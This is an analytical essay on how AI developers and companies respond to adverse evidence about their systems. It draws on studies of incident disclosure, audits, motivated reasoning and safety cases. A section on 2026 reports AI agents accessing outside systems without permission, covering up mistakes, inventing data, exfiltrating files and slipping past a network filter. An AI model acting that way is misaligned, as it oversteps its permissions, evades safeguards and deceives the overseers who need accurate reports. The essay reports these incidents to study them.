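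Developers also tended to rank risks higher when they didn't know how to fix them. One developer put leaks of proprietary data near the top because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. This is some evidence against the idea that developers avoid their hardest problems, since people who avoid unpleasant conclusions might be expected to rank such risks lower. But an interviewer had just asked the developers about these risks, which made them easier to admit.

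Many of the teams had few figures to respond to. Ten developers said they struggled to measure risks at all. One, whose agent handled legal and compliance questions, said "there is almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Another needed test cases from a client and couldn't get enough of them. Such a team will seldom get a bad result from its own tests, and because any outside figure will describe somebody else's system, the team can easily object that it doesn't apply. By contrast, one developer had set a minimum in advance and said that an agent scoring below 80% was "actively harming your system", so that team would find it harder to explain away a score of 75%.

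The sample probably makes developers look more attentive to risk than they are, because Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on reducing risks in their products. The participants and the three researchers who coded the interviews all worked for the same company, though the researchers discussed the coding with colleagues outside it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a survey of people who build software on AI models, found a similar but slight difference in priorities. Respondents reworked their systems more often over worries about the model's behavior than about misuse, averaging 3.24 against 2.98 on the survey's frequency scale.

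### Students and the incident database

No published experiment seems to have measured how developers' risk estimates change after they see an adverse figure about their own product, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. A researcher could adapt the IBM ranking exercise to do this. Suppose a team's agent has passed one safety test and failed another of similar quality. Each developer on the team would rank their five risks, see one of the two results, chosen by coin toss, and then rank the risks again. Everyone would see a true result, and the researcher could compare how far good and bad news moved the rankings.

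The closest thing to a before-and-after study of developers is *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023), which surveyed students who might become developers. It describes an 80-minute class built around the database for a graduate course on AI and society. Each student looked through a page of ten incidents and examined one closely. Teams then found a recent incident missing from the database and submitted it. Thirty students completed questionnaires both before the class and within three days after it.

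Two-thirds of the students said the database made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it made them less so. The questionnaires also asked which value developers most urgently need to address. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues think this is because the database contains so many accidents and because the companies responsible seldom faced serious consequences.

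Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the database. Two of the researchers also taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them. Five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the 20 without that training. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers also split the class in other ways, which made a chance gap more likely. The trained students may also have leaned toward accountability from the start.

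The class seemed to change students' sense of how common AI failures were. One wrote that they hadn't realized "there were so many incidents". The students had good reason to conclude that more kinds of failure were possible than they had imagined, but not that a typical system was more likely to fail.

Feffer and colleagues also asked students where they had heard about uses of AI. Most had learned about the exciting uses from courses and research, and about the worrying ones mainly from social media and personal experience. Developers who first learned about AI this way may come to think of bad news about it as less reliable than good news, though the study didn't test this.

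Students who haven't built a product can show that people with technical training take an interest in past failures when a teacher gives them an hour to look. But developers reading about a failure of their own system have a product to defend, which gives them reasons to resist.

### How companies respond in public

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged articles that contain a response from the company behind a system. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents and found a tagged response for only 48. Among incidents added since the tagging began, 5.8% had one.

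Even that figure is too high, because the editors used the tag loosely. Of the 163 tagged articles, 97% contained no official response from a developer or deployer. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, and others quoted a spokesperson approached by a journalist. When reporters asked about articles by apparently fictitious authors in *Sports Illustrated*, the magazine's publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans had written them.

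Only five articles contained an official response that the company had volunteered. One such response was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another was Google's statement that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical pictures. According to the study, these companies promised to learn and improve but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would change.

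Responses were less common when one company had both built and deployed the system. These cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is surprising, since it should be obvious who ought to answer. But there were only 48 responses, so the shortfall is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. The database would also lack any explanation a company posted on its own website if nobody submitted an article about it.

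### Silence in securities filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, so their filings are a more consistent record than press articles. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) searched more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the mentions were generic.

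Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies report failures that have already happened. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident | 4 |
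| A lawsuit or investigation that resulted from it | 3 |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies disclosed 7 of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. The general language in their filings was often only loosely relevant, and matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a filing might warn that chatbots can make mistakes, even though the incident involved a chatbot leaking private data.

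The count of seven is slightly uncertain because a second coder disagreed about all three legal cases. The searches could also have missed some disclosures. To check, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing new. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, the searches would have missed about 20 disclosures among the other 300 incidents, and companies would still have disclosed fewer than one in ten incidents.

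The law gives companies a reason to leave these incidents out of their annual reports even if they take them seriously. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an uncertain event, that depends on how likely it is and how much it would cost. Suppose a company with an annual profit of $50 billion learns that its chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, and its lawyers see a 10% chance of paying $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, or 0.004% of a year's profit, so the company could leave the complaint out of the report even if its lawyers and engineers accepted every detail.

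The seven disclosures fit this explanation. Zillow reported its incident after losing about $304 million closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Most of the others had led to lawsuits or investigations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or the 57 involving generative AI errors, appeared in a filing. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they didn't judge whether any company had a duty to disclose, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period.

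Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 that did limited harm (1.9%). With so few disclosures, the study could have missed even a large difference in how often companies disclose the two kinds of incident. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the results come mostly from a few firms. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

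A company can know much more about an incident than it says, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met California regulators the day after the crash. The staff tried to play a video of the dragging but didn't mention it aloud. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. Their silence didn't come from disbelief, since people at the company had accepted the bad news almost at once.

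Companies could also reveal their products' problems in published research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classified papers by five leading AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as hallucinations, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid research that could make their products look bad.

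The comparison with universities weakens this argument. Only 6% of the academic papers dealt with these problems, although academics have less commercial reason to avoid them. Academics may neglect them because companies keep the data on how people use AI, which would also be concerning. But a low share of papers doesn't show that companies ignore the problems internally. The study also excluded system cards, where developers publish many of their least flattering results.

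### Being named in an audit

Two audits of facial-analysis software allow a more direct test, because researchers published bad figures about named products and then measured some of the products again. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The test set was 1,270 pictures of politicians from three African and three European countries. All three programs were wrong about less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men but at least a fifth of the darker-skinned women.

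Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, six months after the first results came out, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They added programs from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | – | 31.4% |
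| Kairos | – | 22.5% |

Microsoft's errors on the roughly 270 pictures of darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to four, too large a drop to be due to chance. Microsoft said that it had retrained its program on a wider range of faces. The two companies that the first audit hadn't named made about as many errors as the named companies had made in that audit.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming the companies led them to act. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's program earlier, so those programs might have been improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of pictures the researchers would use and could have prepared for them, so the improvement might be smaller on other faces. And a company might retrain its software to end the bad publicity without thinking the figure was fair. Still, the companies treated the errors as worth fixing, and a press statement alone would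 not have shown that.

Even a company that accepts a bad figure can overstate its progress. In early 2018, IBM tested its new program on its own collection of politicians' photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The second audit found a rate of 17%. Different photographs may explain some of the gap, but customers who relied on IBM's test would have expected far fewer errors than the auditors found.

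Amazon disputed the method, arguing that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a photograph, the task police wanted the software for. It also said that the researchers had used an outdated version and ignored its advice to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. In its own test of more than 12,000 pictures, Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

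Some of these objections had merit. A program can be bad at guessing gender and good at matching faces, so the 31.4% figure was not the rate at which police would identify the wrong person. But the auditors had measured errors in guessing gender, and Amazon sold that feature too. Testing the new version on the same pictures could have settled the objection about the version. Amazon offered its own test instead and apparently didn't release the images, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

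Amazon may have sincerely believed its own test. To show that it discounted the audit because the results were unfavorable, one would need to know whether it would have raised the same objections to an audit in which it did well. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. It said it wanted to give Congress time to pass rules, so the decision is poor evidence that it had changed its mind about the error rates.

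### Pauses and delays in 2026

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training repeatedly accessed outside computer systems without permission. The companies' responses included disclosing the incidents publicly, blaming the test set-up, and pausing work.

Outsiders often learned of the incidents late. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's July 30 disclosure covered tests going back to April. A company may disclose an incident late because it kept quiet or because it hadn't noticed. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts, so at least some of its delay came from not having looked. That is a failure of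 monitoring and has little to do with how the company weighs evidence it already has.

The companies also chose how to describe the incidents. Mother Jones reports that on September 16 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", in which models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet. OpenAI promised to investigate and report such cases from then on. Nine days later it said its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it didn't consider any of these interactions a breach.

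That may be the right word, since anyone can visit a public website. But if OpenAI counted only breaches, these cases would add nothing to its incident rate, just as cracked turbine blades added nothing to NASA's count of engine failures. A developer that wants to learn from such events also has to count the times its agents went somewhere it hadn't expected.

Anthropic partly blamed its test set-up for the break-ins, which can be a way to dismiss an incident. But it also raised its published assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". This is unusually direct evidence that the company changed its view, because it recorded its assessment before and after the bad news. The two labels have no numbers attached, so nobody can tell how large the change was.

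The pauses are stronger evidence than the statements because they delayed the companies' work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

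A costly action, such as pausing training, is better evidence than a public statement that a company's leaders have raised their own estimate of the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance they have. If leaders who had raised their estimate would express concern in public 90% of the time, and leaders who hadn't would do so 70% of the time to reassure customers, then by Bayes' rule a statement of concern raises that chance only to 56%. If the first group would pause training 50% of the time and the second only 15%, a pause raises it from 50% to 77%. A company under enough pressure from regulators or customers might pause whatever its leaders believed, but I think the pauses make it hard to maintain that developers simply ignore bad news about their products.

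Those pauses were also responses to particular incidents, which are easier to learn from than rates. A developer who assumes that agents can't get out of a sandbox has to give up that assumption after one escape. A developer who is told that escapes are twice as common as expected can much more easily dispute the tests.

Despite the August measures, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of the company's report. OpenAI stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the visits to government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It was presumably somewhat confident in its safeguards when it resumed work in August, so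 the later pause suggests that it had updated too little the first time or fixed the wrong problem.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Of these decisions, this one comes closest to a developer acting on an adverse test result about its own product, because the company ran the tests itself and the public had never used the model. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny, and it had less reason to doubt its own tests than an outsider's.

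## How incentives change what people believe about risk

An incentive can change what people say or what they believe about a risk. Suppose an AI company pays an engineer partly in shares, and the engineer tells a reporter that an outside test showing a high failure rate is flawed. The shares may have led the engineer to criticize a result they privately accept, or to sincerely believe the test is flawed.

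An engineer who lies about a system's failure rate still knows the higher figure, and can plan for it or report it to a regulator in confidence. A law that protects whistleblowers won't reveal that figure if the engineer sincerely thinks the test that produced it is flawed, because the engineer doesn't believe there is a higher rate to report.

### Telling concealment from sincere belief

Answering anonymously removes most of the reward for saying what an employer wants to hear. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for protection for people who raise concerns about risk. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left it gave theirs. Those four were evidently still worried while working there, but would not say so under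 their own names. But anonymity doesn't change what people believe, so someone whose job has persuaded them that the risk is low will say so in an anonymous survey too.

People who bet on a claim lose money if it is false. Bets work well for an incident rate that somebody will publish next year, but badly for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect. One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 by then, and he would break even if the chance of doom were about 35%. But the sum is so small that the bet is hardly more than a public statement.

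People reveal their beliefs by what they give up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million for refusing. OpenAI later said that it would not take back such shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincerely concerned about AI risk, though it doesn't show that he was right about it.

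*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews several laboratory experiments that paid people for accuracy and also gave them a stake in the answer. In one, by Mayraz (2011), participants predicted a future price from a chart of past prices. Some would receive more money if the price turned out high and others if it turned out low, and everyone earned a bonus for an accurate prediction. Those who gained from a high price predicted higher prices than those who gained from a low one, and paying more for accuracy did not shrink the difference. If participants who gained from a high price had been hedging, they would have predicted lower prices, so that the accuracy bonus would compensate them if the price turned out low.

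A stake doesn't always have this effect. Bénabou also describes two experiments in which people responded too little to bad news about how they ranked in intelligence or looks, but didn't do this when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random. Barron (2021) gave people good and bad news about how much money they stood to win and found no difference in how strongly they responded to each. People may protect their opinion of themselves more than their expected winnings. If so, a developer's pride in a product could distort their judgment more than their shares do.

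### Litigants who knew their side

The best-known experiment on roles and beliefs is a mock lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle.

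Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants. The defendant started with $10, and each side lost 50 cents in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect. A pair who settled at that figure immediately would leave with about $3 for the plaintiff and $7 for the defendant. Holding out to the end would lose half the money to fees, leaving the plaintiff with $0.56 and the defendant with $4.44.

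Some participants learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before they read the case file. Others learned only after they had read it and predicted the award. Among those who knew their roles first, plaintiffs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than defendants did. Among the others, the gap was about $6,900, which could only have been chance because nobody knew their role when they made the prediction. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

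Both groups had the same money at stake, so greed alone can't explain why one group settled so much more often. Random assignment also rules out differences in what people believed beforehand. People's roles apparently affected how they read the evidence, and they lost money by acting on their conclusions. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found largely similar results.

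In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students, who knew their roles from the start and bargained in pairs for points toward a course grade. Half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making their predictions.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
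| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The remaining gap of $4,676 was smaller than its standard error, so the bias may have disappeared. The weak points were in the file, so the students already knew them, but they hadn't thought much about them until someone asked. This fits Kunda's account, in which people's wishes affect which facts they bring to mind. Telling people about the bias was much less useful. In earlier work by the same researchers, participants who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

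*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews these experiments together with a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked each side which nearby districts were comparable to its own. The unions tended to name districts with higher pay than the boards did, so each side chose comparisons that favored its own case. Autor warns that these answers could be strategic, since a negotiator has reason to claim a Favorable comparison without believing it. The mock lawsuit avoids this problem because the experimenters paid for accurate predictions and had no say over the settlement.

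An AI developer's staff are like the litigants who knew their roles, because they usually join the company before they see its test results. They also often represent someone else's interests, as lawyers do. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side of a case, and they note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments among practicing lawyers too.

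But we shouldn't assume the effect is the same size in AI. Each side in a lawsuit has an opponent and a case to argue, whereas an engineer may just want to know whether the agent works. The case file was also open to interpretation, as legal testimony usually is. An engineer who has watched an agent delete the same files 30 times has less room to interpret the evidence as they wish. The effect would probably be larger when a team has to decide whether an ambiguous transcript counts as an escape attempt.

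### Auditors and their clients

An accounting firm audits a company's books for the benefit of investors, but the company pays the fee. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued that deliberate corruption explains few of the bad audits that result from this arrangement. They thought most happen because auditors come to see the accounts as their clients do, through many small judgments that each seem reasonable, and they called this process "moral seduction".

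Their paper is mainly an argument, but *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) had already described experiments that support it. Students read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Each played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them, and estimated the company's value. The sellers' auditors publicly gave higher values than the buyers' auditors.

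The experimenters then asked the auditors for a private estimate and paid them for getting close to the value that impartial experts had given. This gave auditors who were only pleasing their clients a reason to change their estimates, but the sellers' auditors still put the value about 30% higher on average. They seem to have believed what they had said, though some may have come to believe it by saying it.

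In another study, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company being audited had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though nobody paid them to favor the client. A real relationship that lasts for years might have a larger effect than an imagined one, although real auditors also face lawsuits and inspections, which the experiment left out.

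An outside firm that tests AI models for the companies that build them is in a similar position, particularly if it hopes to test the next model. These experiments suggest that its judgment could be biased even if it is honest. They don't show that its reports are biased, and an evaluator that counts failures by a rule fixed in advance makes fewer judgments than an accountant deciding whether a doubtful debt is worth anything.

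### The traders' own houses

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, and lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who worked on these securities called them garbage. Many critics concluded that the bankers had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at what people in these jobs did with their own homes.

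Cheng and colleagues compared 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, taken from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006, with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law. They used public records to see which properties each person had bought and sold. Anyone who knew that prices were about to collapse could have sold in 2004–2006. Because the date of a crash is hard to predict, the researchers also looked for a weaker sign of awareness, which was neither buying a second home nor moving to a more expensive one.

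The securitization managers showed neither sign. They bought more housing during the boom, especially second homes and more expensive replacements, and their properties performed significantly worse than those of either comparison group. Managers whose firms later did badly on the stock market made particularly poor choices with their own homes. After 2006, the managers also put homes they had bought in the boom back on the market unusually fast, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

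These people had strong reasons to get their own house purchases right, and no employer was reviewing those decisions. Their behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea that many of them secretly expected the market to collapse. The emails may still have been sincere, since the managers were not subprime borrowers, and a trader could think a particular bundle of loans was garbage while expecting house prices in general to hold. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing elsewhere, though they point out that doing so was difficult and expensive.

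It is less clear whether the managers' jobs made them optimistic. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, and even a careful reader of the evidence might have missed the bubble. Large bonuses could explain some purchases, but the analysts worked for similar firms and presumably received bonuses too.

Bénabou cites a study by Foote and colleagues (2012), which found that banks' analysts predicted fairly well how mortgage securities would perform if house prices fell. Their error was to think such a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop. Similarly, an AI company could accurately describe how an agent might escape but badly underestimate how often it will.

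AI researchers own nothing that would reveal their beliefs as well as a house did. Cheng and colleagues regard company shares as weaker evidence, because employees may hold them out of loyalty. Shares are even weaker evidence of beliefs about the worst risks. An employee who expects a scandal over deleted files should sell, but one who fears human extinction loses nothing by keeping the shares, because money would then be worthless too.

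### How denial spreads through a group

The litigants read the evidence alone, whereas the managers worked among colleagues with the same stake. Bénabou's model shows how denial could spread through such a group even if nobody copies anybody else. It has five steps:

1. Everyone in a group sees the same news about a joint project. The chance of good news is q. The project's value is H if the news is good and L if it is bad.
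2. After bad news, each member either faces it or denies it by forgetting it or explaining it away.
3. Members who face the news stop working on the project. Members in denial carry on, at a personal cost c.
4. While they wait for the outcome, members enjoy or dread what they expect. The number s measures how much this feeling matters compared with the outcome itself.
5. The outcome arrives. A share a of each member's result depends on their own decision to carry on, and the rest depends on everyone else's.

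With effort equal to 1 for a member who carries on and 0 for one who stops, each member's result after bad news is

L × [a × own effort + (1 − a) × average effort of the others]

When an activity still earns a positive return in bad times, people who know the bad news benefit if others deny it and carry on. Bénabou gives the example of bank employees who keep making ordinary, safe loans in a mild recession. The loans earn less than in a boom, but a colleague who knows about the recession still benefits from them. That makes the truth easier to bear, so denial by some employees gives others less reason to deny the recession themselves.

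If L is below zero, the others' denial does harm. A member who faces the news knows that colleagues are making things worse, and dreads the result. Denial relieves that dread, so the motive to deny grows as more colleagues do it.

When this effect is strong enough, the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. The condition is

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

The right-hand side is the harm that everyone else's denial does to a member, which only a realist dreads. The left-hand side is how much less comforting denial becomes once it is a habit. People who know that they tend to ignore warnings can't be sure that no warning came, so they expect only the project's average value, which is (1 − q)(H − L) below H. If the condition holds, denial raises a member's hopes more when everyone else is in denial than when nobody else is, so both outcomes are possible for some range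 of s.

### Five laboratories in a race

This example applies the model to AI with invented numbers. Five equally large laboratories are racing to build a more powerful model, and each laboratory's leader decides whether to continue. A fifth of the consequences for each leader depends on their own laboratory, so a is 0.2. The technology is worth 10 to each leader if people can control it and −10 if they can't. The leaders began with an 80% chance of good news, continuing lowers each leader's payoff by 1, and s is 0.25. Then tests that all five can see bring the bad news. The condition holds because the left-hand side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right-hand side is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

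If the other four leaders face the result and stop, a leader who also stops gets 0. A leader who denies the result loses 1 by continuing and eventually loses another 0.2 × 10 = 2, but meanwhile gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from the pleasure of expecting 10. The total is −0.5, so facing the result is better.

Now suppose the other four leaders deny the result and continue. A leader who accepts the result and stops will still lose 0.8 × 10 = 8, and dreading this loss takes away another 2, for a total of −10. A leader who joins the denial loses 1 and eventually the full 10, but in the meantime expects a payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and looking forward to it is worth 1.5. The total is −9.5, so denial is slightly better.

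| | Leader faces the result | Leader denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Other four face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Other four deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

All five would be far better off if they all accepted the result, but once the other four deny it, no one gains by being the only one to accept it.

Unlike a real race, the model has no prize for finishing first. If the winner stood to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, a leader could fully accept the bad news and continue anyway, so continuing to race doesn't show that a laboratory is in denial. Real companies also keep some test results to themselves, and a leader who stopped might persuade others to stop, which the model rules out.

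Bénabou expects shared denial mainly in enterprises with new and complex technology, a profitable upside, and a small chance of disaster, and also where members can't easily leave. AI is new and complex. Its researchers can change jobs more easily than most people, but they can't escape the consequences if AI goes badly wrong for everyone, and Bénabou names global warming as a problem of that kind. In a version of the model with bosses and subordinates, subordinates adopt their bosses' beliefs, because a manager's mistakes harm the staff more than the staff's mistakes harm the manager. If that holds in AI companies, the chief executive's beliefs about risk matter more than the engineers' average opinion.

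The model shows only that denial could spread this way. Bénabou supports the model with case studies of NASA, Enron and several banks, but acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

### Writing the case for one's own system

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer writing one is much like the litigants who knew their side before they read the case file, because the document is meant to support a conclusion the developer already hopes to reach.

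Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The year before, BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case, a written argument that it was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued that anyone asked to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

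Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems, and they want outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in a safety case. Developers may miss a fault because they have a motive to overlook it, or simply because they have worked on the system for a year and are used to it. An outsider could help in either case.

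Their calculations also show how little bias it would take to spoil a safety case. They examined a fragment of an argument that a model couldn't help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

Suppose the evidence justified only 97% confidence in each of the argument's seven components. Confidence in the whole argument should then be 0.97^7, or about 81%. A developer who rounded each judgment up by just over two percentage points would estimate a 5% chance that the argument fails, when the evidence implies about 19%. No single judgment would look dishonest, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might not object to any.

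Writing a safety case can also counter wishful thinking, because it forces a developer to state claims that others can challenge. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a case even when the numbers are hard to defend. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger by giving engineers identical results and asking half to argue for release and half against it.

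### Who joins and who leaves

If working for an AI company lowers people's estimates of risk, its staff should be less worried than otherwise similar people outside it. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare current staff, former staff and outsiders on the same questions about risk. Field's survey of AI experts included too few people from industry to allow that comparison.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Statements like this are evidence of what some former employees think, but not of whether leaving changed their beliefs or only made them easier to voice. Former staff who aren't worried also have little reason to say so publicly.

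Even a good survey would be hard to interpret, because people choose where to work. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 100 staff put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and the other 50 put it at 20%.

| | Staff | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 11% |
| If 30 of the worried staff leave | 70 | 7% |
| If 30 worried people join instead | 130 | 13% |

Nobody in this example changes their mind. If the 30 worried staff left, a survey would find former staff at 20% and current staff at 7%, which could be mistaken for proof that salaries had distorted the beliefs of those who stayed. If the laboratory instead hired 30 worried people to work on safety, its staff might look more alarmed than outsiders, and an incentive that was lowering everyone's estimate could go unnoticed. In practice, concern about risk leads some people to leave AI developers and others to join them. In 2021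 a group of OpenAI staff did both when they left to found Anthropic, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety.

Some critics think the industry's incentives lead it to state higher risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilization to distract politicians from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in building more powerful models, but that none of them paused.

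Comparing words with deeds is a fair test, but it reveals less about AI executives than about the securitization managers Cheng and colleagues studied, because an executive who sincerely feared the technology might still see no point in pausing while competitors carried on. Kayser-Bril offers no evidence of what the executives privately believed. Some of them also expressed the fear before they had a company to protect. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He may have exaggerated the worry later, but he is unlikely to have invented it to influence regulators in 2023.

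Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate selection from a change of belief. They could ask everyone offered a job at an AI lab to estimate the risk anonymously, then ask them again a year later, whether or not they took the job. If estimates fell only among those who accepted, selection could not explain the fall. Even then, those people might have lowered their estimates for a legitimate reason, after seeing evidence about the lab's safeguards that outsiders never see.

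## Audits, thresholds and reporting duties

Evidence that a system is riskier than expected has an effect only if the people responsible for the system see it, weigh it fairly, admit it to others and act on it. A rule that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others. For example, requiring a developer to publish its test results doesn't ensure that its engineers believe them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

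The strongest evidence on audits comes from factories rather than AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested new rules for auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

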